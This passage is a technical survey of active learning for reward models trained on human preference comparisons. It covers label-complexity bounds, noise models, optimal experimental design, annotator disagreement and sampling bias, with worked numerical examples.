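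A learner that writes its own queries still has to search for rare cases. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studied linear rules that give the rarer label to only a share p of examples. Such a learner needs on the order of 1/p queries, or 1/ε if that is smaller, because it has to find some examples with the rarer label.

### The star number

The 100-proxy pool is an instance of a general structure called a star. A star consists of a central hypothesis and a set of examples such that, for each example, some other hypothesis differs from the central one on that example and on no other in the set. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) defines the star number s as the size of the largest such set. In the 100-proxy pool, the intended reward is the central hypothesis and the set contains one pair from each slice, so s is 100.

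For noiseless labels, they prove that in the worst case a learner needs at least on the order of s or 1/ε labels, whichever is smaller, where s is the star number. If s is finite, some learner needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels as ε shrinks. If s is infinite, there are pools where the number of labels needed grows as 1/ε even with the best choice of queries, just as it does when queries are chosen at random. They also show that s equals the largest disagreement coefficient over all pools and central hypotheses.

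This difference shows up in the star number, which is 2 for cut-offs on a line and 100 for the 100 proxies. The VC dimension is 1 for both.

Infinite star numbers are common. Hanneke and Yang give the example of rules that label a point yes if it falls within some interval on a line. An interval can be narrow enough to contain any one point and none of the others, so a star can have any number of points. If every interval must have length at least w on a line of length 1, the star number falls to roughly 2/w. Linear rules on a plane also have an infinite star number, so rewards with just three weighted features do too.

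Suppose the intended reward counts only accuracy, and the better answer leads by 1 point in each of 100 pairs. Suppose also that when the pairs are plotted by how much their answers differ in length and in friendliness, the points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. For each point, there is a rival reward that also subtracts 1.001 points per unit of distance in that point's direction. Under this rival, the better answer trails by 0.001 points on that pair but still leads by about 0.001 on the nearest pairs, 3.6 degrees away. Each rival therefore reverses exactly one choice, and a circle with more pairs would allow more rivals.

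With 100 features pointing equally in all directions, the coefficient was only 25 despite the infinite star number, because arrangements like the circle don't dominate such a pool. So whether disagreement saves labels for a weighted reward depends on which pairs are in the pool.

The circle also shows that these measures can exaggerate the difficulty, since they depend only on which answer a hypothesis favours. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the intended reward gives the better answer a 73% chance of being chosen on every pair in the circle. A rival gives that answer about a 50% chance on the pair it reverses and on neighbouring pairs, rising to 88% on the opposite side. The predictions differ over most of the circle, so labels on many pairs would be evidence against the rival.

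### When no hypothesis fits every label

CAL discards a hypothesis after a single contradiction, so one mistaken answer can permanently remove the intended reward. If people mislabel one pair in ten, the intended reward has a 35% chance of surviving ten queries. In the 100-proxy example, it has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving all 100 queries.

Balcan and colleagues repaired this with an algorithm called A² (for "agnostic active"), which assumes nothing about where the errors come from. People may answer inconsistently, or the hypotheses may simply not include the rule that people follow. The algorithm works in rounds:

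1. Label a random sample of pairs from the region of disagreement.
2. Use the labels to calculate a lower and an upper limit on each hypothesis's error rate in that region.
3. Remove a hypothesis if its lower limit is above another hypothesis's upper limit.
4. When the region has shrunk by half, start again inside the smaller region.

The surviving hypotheses all agree outside the region, so they make the same errors there and differ only in their errors inside it. If the region covers 2% of the pool, knowing the error rates inside it to within 50 percentage points is enough to compare the hypotheses to within 1 point overall. The algorithm can therefore find a nearly best hypothesis with fewer labels than it would take to measure that hypothesis's error rate.

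Let η be the error rate of the best hypothesis, and let ε now be how much worse than the best the chosen one may be. Balcan and colleagues prove that A² never needs many more labels than learning from randomly chosen examples. For cut-offs on a line, it needs only about log(1/ε) labels if η is below ε/16. This condition is strict, because for an ε of 1%, people must contradict the best hypothesis on fewer than one pair in 1,600. When η is larger than ε, the number of labels grows as η²/ε², which matches a lower bound that Kääriäinen proved for every active learner.

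A simple case shows where that bound comes from. Suppose two rewards make opposite predictions on 20% of the pairs, and people's choices on those pairs agree with the better reward 52.5% of the time. On all other pairs, both rewards always match people's choices. Their overall error rates are then 9.5% and 10.5%, a difference of 1 percentage point. A learner needs about 1,100 labels from the disputed pairs to have a 95% chance of picking the better reward. If pairs are selected at random, it needs five times as many labels, because only one pair in five is disputed.

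If the difference between the rewards were 0.1 points instead of 1, both methods would need 100 times as many labels. Targeting would still reduce the number of labels by a factor of five, but this factor no longer grows as the engineer aims for a smaller error. In general, random selection needs on the order of η/ε² labels, so choosing queries can save at most a factor of about 1/η in such cases. This limit is about 10 if people contradict the best reward 10% of the time, and about 4 if they do so 25% of the time.

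### Noise that does less damage

In the worst case, all the noise is in the pairs on which the hypotheses disagree. But if a clear majority of people favour one answer on every pair, and some hypothesis always picks the majority answer, Hanneke and Yang show that the number of labels needed again grows as log(1/ε) whenever the star number is finite. If at most a share β of answers go against the majority on any pair, the noise mainly multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2β)², which is 4 when β is 25%.

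The 100-proxy example fits this pattern. Suppose people choose the better answer 75% of the time, and the learner keeps asking about each slice until one hypothesis is seven labels ahead. If people's errors are independent, this takes about 14 labels per slice, or 1,400 in total, and the chance that at least one of the 100 tests gives the wrong result is just under 5%.

Real preference data contain near-ties, where no answer has a clear majority. If reward gaps vary smoothly across the pool, near-ties become rarer in proportion to the margin, so people will split between 49% and 51% on about a tenth as many pairs as they split between 40% and 60%. Hanneke and Yang cover this as one case of a condition called Tsybakov noise. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, random selection then needs 1/ε^1.5 labels and their active learner needs 1/ε. That is a tenfold saving for an ε of 1% and a hundredfold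 saving for 0.01%, and it holds even when the star number is infinite. Their learner achieves this partly by limiting its queries on near-ties. But the result requires that one of the hypotheses always favours the answer that most people would choose.

More specific assumptions allow even larger savings. The Bradley-Terry formula with weighted features is a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes. In an example from *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025), a learner searches a line for the point where both answers become equally likely. It queries the midpoint repeatedly until it has estimated the chance of a yes to within 1/16, and then keeps one half of the line. The number of labels needed grows only slightly faster than log(1/ε), whereas random selection needs on the order of 1/ε². The saving is exponential even though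 people answer inconsistently, because the learner is given the formula that generates the inconsistency.

### Does active learning always beat random labels?

Without such assumptions, theorists were long unable to show that active learning always helps. Hanneke recounts that in 2007 he bounded the number of labels A² needs in terms of the disagreement coefficient, and that Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni improved the result that year with a simpler algorithm. The best general bounds that followed had the form θ · d · η²/ε². Random selection needs about d · η/ε² labels, so these bounds guarantee a saving only if θ is below 1/η. If people contradict the best reward 10% of the time, θ must be below 10. For 100 features pointing equally in all directions, θ is about 25, so the bounds guarantee no saving.

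The same limit applies to other algorithms. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) counts the labels a learner requests as it goes through n examples, and finds a term proportional to η · n that no algorithm can avoid in the worst case. As n grows, the share of examples it has to query falls towards zero if η is zero, and otherwise levels off. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008), which reweights labels to correct for how the learner chose them, extends the disagreement coefficient from right-or-wrong predictions to graded losses like the one engineers minimise when fitting a reward model. For linear rules on a uniform pool, the coefficient still grows no faster than the square root of the number of features.

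In June 2025, *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* described it as the accepted view that active learning can't, in general, do significantly better than labeling randomly chosen examples when nothing is assumed about the labels. Later that year, Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that it can always do better. He gives an algorithm whose leading term, the part of the label count that dominates for small ε, no longer contains θ or any similar quantity. For every set of hypotheses, this term is proportional to η times the number of labels needed when examples are chosen at random.

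The result settles a question that had been open for about two decades, but the saving is modest when labels are noisy. If people contradict the best reward 25% of the time, the leading term is about a quarter of what random selection needs, up to a constant factor, however small the target error. The obstacle in the 100-proxy example also remains, because Hanneke and Yang's lower bound for noisy labels still includes the smaller of s and 1/ε as a separate term. The η²/ε² term exceeds 1/ε only when ε is below η², which is 1% when η is 10%.

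### What changes with neural reward models

Running CAL requires checking whether two hypotheses that fit the existing labels can disagree on the next pair. With neural networks, one could train one network on those labels plus "A is better" and another on those labels plus "B is better", then check whether both fit. A large network can usually fit either label, so the region of disagreement covers nearly all the unlabelled pairs and CAL requests almost every label. For the same reason, the star number is at least as large as any realistic labelling budget, so bounds based on it are of little use.

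In practice, engineers replace the version space with a committee of a few trained networks. This makes the region of disagreement small enough to be useful, because training favours some of the networks that fit the labels over others. The bounds don't account for this preference. Their guarantee that the intended reward survives depends on the learner considering every hypothesis, which a committee of a few networks doesn't do. Theorists are still working out the coefficient for much simpler models. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives a bound for decision trees, which classify examples through a series of tests.

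The bounds also cover only error on the pool. A proxy that fails on 0.01% of the pairs meets a target error of 0.1%. An engineer could set a smaller target, which takes few extra labels when the number of labels grows with log(1/ε), but no target on the pool is small enough if the policy writes answers unlike any in the pool.

Another assumption is that the learner updates its hypotheses after every label, but engineers usually send queries in batches. For cut-offs on a line, ten questions asked at once can divide the line into only eleven parts, while ten asked one after another can distinguish 1,024. Batching loses nothing in the 100-proxy example, because the learner has to test every slice regardless of earlier answers.

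Some guarantees do cover neural networks. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, points out that most existing results depend on low noise and simple models. He develops active learning algorithms for neural networks that need close to the smallest possible number of labels under Tsybakov noise. He also lets the learner abstain from uncertain predictions for a small penalty. The learner then doesn't have to find out which way people lean on near-ties, and the exponential saving returns without assuming low noise. A reward model can't abstain in quite this way, because the policy needs a score for every answer it writes. But it can give two answers almost the same score, which is the right prediction under the Bradley-Terry formula when people are nearly evenly split between them.

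## Which comparisons teach most when people answer inconsistently?

The label counts in these results describe whole series of queries. To choose between two pairs, an engineer needs to know how informative a single answer is when the same person might have answered differently. The Fisher information measures this and has a simple form under the Bradley-Terry formula.

### What is one answer worth?

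Suppose answers A and B differ by x in one feature, and each unit of that feature is worth w points. People choose A with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−wx), and the engineer wants to estimate w. A label helps if a slightly different w would have made the recorded choice noticeably more or less probable. The Fisher information therefore starts from the slope of the choice's log-probability with respect to w, which is (1 − p)x if the person chose A and −px if they chose B. Squaring each slope and weighting it by how often that choice occurs gives

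p · (1 − p)²x² + (1 − p) · p²x² = p(1 − p)x²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when people split evenly, 0.09 when they split 90 to 10, and just under 0.05 when they split 95 to 5. Information from separate labels adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. If x is 1, reaching a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 labels on pairs that split evenly, 278 on pairs that split 90 to 10, and 526 on pairs that split 95 to 5.

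A tie can be a poor query, because the information from a label also depends on the difference x. If two answers differ only in this feature, they tie when x is zero, and the label then provides no information. With w equal to 1, the label provides 0.20 units of information when x is 1, 0.44 when x is 2.4, and 0.17 when x is 5. The peak is at 2.4, where people choose the better answer 92% of the time. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies the formula to reward models and recommends pairs with varied features and moderate reward gaps. It compares a lopsided query to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

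Random answers reduce the information in a comparison most when one option is much better than the other. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a label on a tied pair keeps 81% of the information it would otherwise give about the reward gap. A label on a pair with a gap of 3 points keeps only 44%, because a surprising answer may be a mistake. If 30% of answers are random, the figures fall to 49% and 15%.

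Learning the order of items is easier than learning the gaps between their scores. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) studied how to rank items such as pupils' essays from pairwise judgements. When they replaced 30% of the outcomes with random choices in simulations with moderate noise, the rankings hardly suffered. Random choices pull every choice probability towards 50% without moving any past it, so they don't change the underlying order. But they shrink the estimated gaps unless the model allows for them, and a true gap of 3 points would look like 1.5.

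### Dividing labels between features

With several features, the Fisher information is a matrix, and each label adds p(1 − p) times the products of the pair's feature differences. Suppose that in the pool of 1,000 pairs, people give 2 points to the more accurate answer and 1 point to the longer one. On the 950 common pairs, the more accurate answer leads by 3 points, so p(1 − p) is 0.045, and the labels depend only on the sum of the two weights. On the 50 separating pairs, it leads by 1 point, so p(1 − p) is 0.197, and the labels depend only on the difference between the weights.

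D-optimal design chooses queries to maximise the determinant of this matrix, which makes the joint confidence region for all the weights as small as possible. In the example, the determinant is proportional to the number of labels on common pairs times the number on separating pairs, so D-optimal design splits 100 labels evenly between the two kinds. A random draw would put about 95 on common pairs and 5 on separating ones.

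G-optimal design instead minimises the largest uncertainty about the reward gap of any pair in the pool. The two designs are the same for linear models, according to *Towards the D-Optimal Online Experiment Design for Recommender Selection* (2021). They can differ for preferences, because a choice provides less information about the gap when people mostly choose the same option. A G-optimal design that accounts for this puts 81 of the 100 labels on common pairs, so that it measures the gap of 3 points as precisely as the gap of 1.

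Both calculations require p, which depends on the weights the engineer is trying to learn. Statisticians call such designs locally optimal, a term that *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) applies to paired comparisons. Shen and colleagues use the current reward model's predictions for p and update them after each round. They also point out that D-optimal design is closely related to BALD if it includes the information from earlier labels. When uncertainty about the weights follows a bell curve, its entropy falls as the determinant of the covariance matrix shrinks.

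### When is a choice already settled?

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that these classical designs use labels on pairs whose outcome is already clear. Suppose the confidence interval for one pair's reward gap runs from 1 to 5 points, and another's runs from −0.3 to 0.7. The first interval is four times as wide, so a rule based on width would choose the first pair. But that interval excludes zero, so the engineer already knows which answer people prefer, and only the second pair still needs labels.

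Their objective divides the width of each interval by the size of the gap:

minimise, over ways of dividing the labels, the largest value of (interval width) / |true reward gap| across all pairs

The table shows how each rule would divide 100 labels in the example and gives the gap on each kind of pair in standard errors. A larger gap means more certainty about which answer people prefer.

| Rule | Labels on common / separating pairs | Gap on common pairs | Gap on separating pairs | Standard error of length weight |
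|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95 / 5 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| G-optimal | 81 / 19 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 0.37 |
| D-optimal | 50 / 50 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 0.37 |
| Width divided by gap | 33 / 67 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.43 |

Zhao and Jun's objective makes the least certain choice as certain as possible. But it estimates the weight on length less precisely than either classical design because it assigns few labels to the common pairs, and the engineer needs labels on both kinds of pair to separate the two weights.

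The true gaps are unknown, so their algorithm works in rounds. It starts with a G-optimal sample, estimates the gaps, and drops every pair whose estimated gap is above a threshold. It then halves the threshold and designs the next round for the remaining pairs. At the end, people answer all the chosen queries again, and the algorithm fits the final reward to these new answers. This is necessary because the confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of queries didn't depend on the answers used in the fit.

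Zhao and Jun prove that the algorithm identifies the preferred answer in every pair with any chosen probability below 100%. The leading term in the number of labels it needs is proportional to the square of the smallest ratio that any division of labels could achieve. They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any equally reliable method needs. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the leading term is at most 1/(8p(1 − p)) times that bound, where p is the choice probability on the most lopsided pair. This factor is about 2.8 if the largest gap is 3 points and about 19 if it is 5. The proofs assume that a weighted sum of known features determines people's choice probabilities and that no pair is exactly tied.

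They also propose a simpler greedy rule, which repeatedly queries the pair with the largest value of

(half the interval width) − |estimated reward gap|

In the example with two intervals, the amount the interval must shrink before it excludes zero is −1 for the first pair, whose interval already excludes zero, and 0.3 for the second. Zhao and Jun compare the greedy rule with a G-optimal method on a pool of d pairs, each of which tests a different feature. The gap is 1 point on all but one pair, where it is a small number ε. The G-optimal method cycles through every pair until it has settled the hardest one, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule drops the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, the G-optimal method needs about 10,000 labels and the greedy rule about 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

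One test of the greedy rule used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, turned each answer into a list of features, and training changed only the weights on those features. The learner chose queries in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, training on the greedy rule's queries predicted held-out choices more accurately than training on queries chosen at random or by four active methods. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved slowly. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps, started slowly but eventually almost caught up. The greedy rule combines the signals these two methods use, which would explain why it did well throughout.

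The trained rewards also chose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the chosen answers. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at three labelling budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. Because the judges were also reward models, this test can't reveal a proxy that they share with the trained rewards.

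Zhao and Jun tested the algorithm with rounds on 100 artificial pairs. Of these, 60 had large gaps, and the other 40 had small gaps and involved nearly the same combination of features. The algorithm settled more pairs than any other method after both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did worst because it used its labels on the 40 hard pairs, which gave little information about the other features.

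Identifying the preferred answer in every pair takes many labels and may be the wrong goal for detecting proxies. If people split 51 to 49, the reward gap is 0.04 points, and establishing its sign with 95% confidence takes about 9,600 labels on that pair alone, compared with about 20 for a gap of 1 point. Getting the sign of the smaller gap wrong would hardly affect the trained policy. A rule that stops once the preferred answers are identified also misses partial reliance on length, as vote entropy does.

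### Two reasons for a near-tie

Zhao and Jun treat near-ties as the most informative queries. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that choosing pairs by the average entropy of an ensemble's predictions leads to the questions that people find hardest and answer most randomly. Both positions make sense once we ask why a pair looks tied. If the hypotheses differ only slightly, the mutual information of a query is approximately

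0.72 · p(1 − p) · (variance of the predicted reward gap across hypotheses), in bits

The first factor favours near-ties, but the variance is zero if every hypothesis predicts even odds. A near-tie is therefore worth labelling only when it results from hypotheses that contradict each other.

A pair may be worth asking about even if people are evenly split on it. Suppose one answer is more accurate, the other is clearer, and people value the two differences equally. Before any such pairs are labelled, some hypotheses give more weight to accuracy and others to clarity. A roughly even split in the labels shows that the two weights are about equal, which rules out the hypotheses that strongly favour either one. After 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated reward gap between the two answers is about 0.2 points, and another label would add only about 0.007 bits of information. The remaining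 hypotheses all predict a nearly even split, so the engineer should move on to other pairs.

This may explain why simple entropy sometimes works well. In Jayasinghe and colleagues' simulations, choosing pairs by entropy recovered rankings best at low to moderate noise. Every item had its own unknown score, so at first an uncertain outcome probably reflected missing knowledge more than a real tie. At the highest noise levels, rankings were better under a rule based on the predicted effect of the next comparison, which chose the pair most likely to spread the estimated scores apart relative to their uncertainty.

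### Questions that people cannot answer

Volume removal doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of near-tie. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used it in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* to teach a simulated car to drive. Their method constructs two new movements for a person to compare, chosen to remove as much weight as possible from the hypotheses. It learned the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their queries or didn't construct new ones.

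The difficulty is in what counts as removed. If a hypothesis gave the recorded answer a probability of 60%, Bayes' rule multiplies its weight by 0.6, and volume removal counts the other 0.4 as gone. Let p̄ be the average predicted probability that the person chooses A. If they do, the remaining weight is p̄, and if they choose B, it is 1 − p̄. The expected amount removed is therefore

p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

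A query's score for how much weight it removes from the hypotheses depends only on their average prediction. The score is highest, at one half, when that average is 50%. If the two movements are identical, every hypothesis predicts 50%, so either answer halves every weight. The query gets the highest score, but the answer provides no information because the weights keep the same proportions. This can't happen when people always answer consistently, because an answer then removes weight only from hypotheses it contradicts.

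In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that comparing two identical movements is an optimal query under volume removal. They suggest that the method works in practice because the search for the best query usually gets stuck before it finds this useless one. Volume removal may also choose movements that differ too little for people to tell apart. In their example, a robot needs to know how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite. Volume removal may lead the robot to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

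Bıyık and colleagues instead use BALD's mutual information, which they call information gain. It subtracts a term that they interpret as the person's own uncertainty when answering, so it favours easy questions. Suppose a speed loses 1 point for each metre per second it differs from the person's favourite. Asking about 4.9 and 5.1 provides about 0.007 bits, since no hypothesis predicts more than a 55% chance of either answer. Asking about 2 and 8 divides the hypotheses at the same place but provides about 0.76 bits, about a hundred times as much. Volume removal gives both questions the same score.

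Questions can't stay easy as the robot learns more. Once it knows that the favourite speed is between 4.5 and 5.5, asking someone to compare 2 and 8 provides only about 0.06 bits, and no other pair of speeds does better. Bıyık and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations, where choosing queries by information gain prevented wrong answers mostly among the early queries. They subtract a penalty from each query's information and prove that the robot should stop asking when even the best query provides less information than its penalty.

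In simulations of four tasks with 100 randomly chosen rewards, information gain led to faster learning than the other rule on every task. Adding an "About Equal" answer reduced mistakes under both rules. That answer can also be informative, because it suggests that the two options have similar rewards.

In the user study, 15 people answered queries about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered queries about a real robot arm. In each experiment, participants answered 15 information-gain queries and 15 volume-removal queries, in random order and without knowing which method produced them. They rated the information-gain queries as easier in all three settings. In the two simulated settings, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain queries.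 The study had no random baseline, so it doesn't show how many labels either method saves over random selection. In the separate simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random queries.

The method also uses only the reward gap to predict how easy people will find a question. People can answer confidently and still be wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people who judge language models favour assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help. People comparing a hesitant correct answer with a confident wrong one might find the choice easy and consistently pick the wrong answer, in which case more labels from the same people wouldn't correct the error.

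### Why do annotators disagree?

Kaufmann and colleagues report several measurements of how often people agree. In one early project with language models, researchers choosing the best of four answers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. They agreed with the paid labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. In a later project on summaries, which gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, researchers agreed with labellers 77% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers also agreed with each other about 73% of the time, after a selection process that favoured people who agreed with the researchers.

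If two people each choose A with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the p(1 − p) factor in the Fisher information. Agreement of 73% therefore means that p(1 − p) averages about 0.14. But this average doesn't show how disagreement is distributed across pairs. People could split 84 to 16 on every pair, or they could split evenly on 55% of the pairs and agree completely on the rest.

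In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied where and why people disagree, after obtaining the individual annotations for two datasets previously released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators favoured different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each answer was the clear favourite of at least one annotator.

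The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A disagreement could have several causes. Differences in length were the most common, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and unclear requests to 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which annotators can overlook or weigh differently, contributed to only 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not mistakes by annotators. The exact percentages are uncertain because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes.

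Some people may want longer answers, which complicates the search for a length proxy. Suppose 70% of people reward accuracy by 3 points and the other 30% reward length by 3 points. On the common pairs, everyone chooses the more accurate answer 95% of the time. On the separating pairs, the population chooses it 68% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry reward fits these figures with 1.9 points for accuracy and 1.1 for length, although nobody values both. More labels would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal the two groups.

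Recording who gave each answer would reveal groups with different values. One person's answers on two separating pairs would favour the same feature 57% of the time if everybody held the mixed reward, but 91% of the time if there were two groups. An engineer who suspects different values should therefore ask the same people about several separating pairs, instead of asking a new person each time.

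Standard training hides disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority choice. The models in a committee of this kind may therefore all strongly favour the same answer on a pair that divides people. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. Given one random divisive pair and one random agreed pair, these models were 16 percentage points more likely to identify the divisive one.

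### Whose preferences should the queries cover?

If labellers have the same values but differ in how reliably they answer, the most reliable labeller isn't always the most informative. Kaufmann and colleagues describe models that multiply each person's reward gaps by a rationality coefficient β, which is higher for people who answer more consistently. On a near-tie, a label provides β²/4 units of information about the gap, so doubling β makes one label as informative as four. On a gap of 3 points, raising β from 1 to 2 reduces the information from 0.045 to 0.010. A very reliable person nearly always gives the same answer on a gap that large, so their labels show which option is better but little about the size of the gap. Engineers also need a separate task with known rewards to estimate β, because they can't tell from the labels alone whether a person is consistent or has strong preferences.

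If people have different values, engineers also have to decide whose preferences matter most. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a dataset in which an AI model predicts each person's choices and a limited budget pays for real answers to some queries. They measure how well the dataset represents each person by the average squared error of that person's labels. A query's value is then approximately the error it would remove, multiplied by the priority of the person being asked and by a factor that is larger for people whose labels are currently less accurate.

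Nobody knows the error before asking, so Ding and colleagues estimate it with three other language models. If the AI label gives A a probability of q and the other models' average is m, the expected squared error is

(q − m)² + m(1 − m)

The first term measures disagreement, as a committee does. The second adds value for labelling a comparison the person could answer either way, because their actual answer replaces a guess. This added value suits the paper's goal of an accurate dataset, but not the goal of separating reward hypotheses.

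They tested the method on simulated people, with a budget that covered 20% of the comparisons. When improvements were weighted only by priority, doubling the priority of a randomly chosen tenth of the people directed more than a third of the queries to them. That group's labels became 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate on Ding and colleagues' scale, but average accuracy overall fell.

These choices had much less effect on the trained policies. In two of the datasets, changing the priorities moved each measure of how well the policy predicted people's preferences by at most 0.13 points. The method's advantage over random and entropy-based selection was at least 0.37 points. When the method prioritized both the chosen group and the people with the least accurate labels, real answers to 20% of the queries produced 75% to 86% of the average improvement from using real answers for all of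 them. An earlier method based on model disagreement and varied prompts produced 50% to 59%, and entropy-based selection produced 40% to 49%.

In a small test, 13 human raters ranked responses by how well they suited the invented people, not by their own preferences. Responses from the policy trained with 20% real answers had almost the same average rank as those from the policy trained entirely on real answers, but they were ranked first less often, 27% of the time compared with 38%.

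## How does choosing the labels distort what is learned?

All of these rules are designed to show people an unrepresentative selection of pairs. D-optimal design, for instance, used half of its labels on the separating pairs, which made up 5% of the pool. The labelled pairs therefore differ from the pool as a whole, which statisticians call sampling bias. This bias can lead a reward model to make confident predictions about a kind of answer that nobody has judged.

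### The group that nobody judges

Dasgupta (2011), in *Two Faces of Active Learning*, gives an example with points on a line, where each hypothesis is a cut-off that predicts "no" below it and "yes" above it. The points form four groups, which from left to right hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. The correct labels are all "no" in the first group, all "yes" in the second and fourth, and "no" in the left half of the third and "yes" in its right half. No cut-off labels every point correctly, but one placed between the first and second groups is wrong on only 2.5% of the data.

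If a learner starts with ten random labels, there is a 35% chance that they all come from the two large groups. When this happens, the learner places its cut-off about halfway between those groups, which is inside the middle group, and keeps querying the unlabelled point nearest to its current cut-off. Each answer moves the cut-off slightly, but the cut-off and the queries stay in the middle group. The learner settles where the middle group changes from "no" to "yes". This cut-off gets the other small group entirely wrong, a 5% error that more labels never correct.

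The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose again that people prefer the more detailed of two answers unless it is too many words longer, and that some answers are longer only because they flatter the user:

| Extra words in the longer answer | Share of pool | Answer people choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 45% | Longer |
| 100 to 150, all flattery | 5% | Shorter |
| 200 to 300 | 5% | Longer up to 250 words, shorter beyond |
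| Over 500 | 45% | Shorter |

A learner that queries pairs near its cut-off converges on 250 words and never queries pairs with flattering answers. It predicts that people will choose every flattering answer. If its reward gaps grow with distance from the cut-off, it is even more confident about these pairs than about the ones it has queried. The error affects only 5% of the pool, but training a policy on this reward would not discourage flattery.

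### Keeping the rival hypotheses

A learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the labels avoids this problem. After ten labels from the two large groups, any cut-off between 50 and 500 words still fits. Some of these cut-offs favour the flattering answers and others don't, so the flattering pairs lie in the region of disagreement and the learner queries them. The shortcut of querying near the boundary uses only one hypothesis, so it can't detect that another, which fits the labels equally well, would treat those pairs differently.

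No cut-off fits every label here, so the learner can't discard a hypothesis after a single contradiction. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni's 2007 algorithm keeps every hypothesis whose error so far is within a margin of the lowest. When all the remaining hypotheses predict the same label for a pair, the algorithm adds the pair to the training data with that label instead of querying it. As with A², wrong labels on these pairs don't change how the remaining hypotheses rank. Since every pair gets a label, the training data also keep the proportions of the pool. In the flattery example, cut-offs of 75 and 250 words give different labels to 7.5% of pairs, and people's labels match the 75-word cut-off on two-thirds of those. With a little over 20 labels on such pairs, the learner has a 95% chance of picking the better cut-off.

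This caution delays the reduction in labels. Dasgupta tested the algorithm on a simulated task with ten features. The test used the tightest margin that would keep the best hypothesis, a value a real learner couldn't know. The algorithm did no better than random selection until its error had fallen to about 8%, but after 50 queries it reached an error that random selection needed about 500 labels to match.

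*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* warns that even with a margin, a problem such as an approximation in the computation can permanently exclude the best hypothesis. A committee of a few networks gives even less protection, because it will query the flattering pairs only if its members happen to disagree about flattery.

### Random draws within clusters

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, protect small groups without keeping track of hypotheses. Their learner first arranges the unlabelled points in a tree that repeatedly splits one large cluster into smaller ones. It may choose which cluster to query, but it must label a random point from that cluster, so the labels give a fair estimate of how mixed the cluster is. If the cluster is mixed, the learner moves on to its subclusters and reuses the labels it already has. If it is nearly uniform,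 the learner queries it less often but doesn't stop. Each point then receives the majority label of its cluster. The learner must build the tree without using the labels, because a split chosen to separate them would make each half look purer than it is.

In the flattery example, one cluster might contain all the pairs with up to 150 extra words. A tenth of these are flattering, so a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one flattering pair. Once the labels show that the cluster is mixed, the learner can split off the flattering pairs and query them separately.

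Dasgupta and Hsu prove that if the tree contains a division into m nearly uniform clusters, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to m. They also consider a case where the method wastes labels. If one cluster has 5% minority labels and another of the same size has 50%, the learner queries the second ten times as often, but splitting it further achieves nothing if people are divided on those pairs. They show that this waste is limited, since either the learner still queries improvable clusters at least half as often as random selection would, or its error is already at most about twice that of the best division, plus sampling error.

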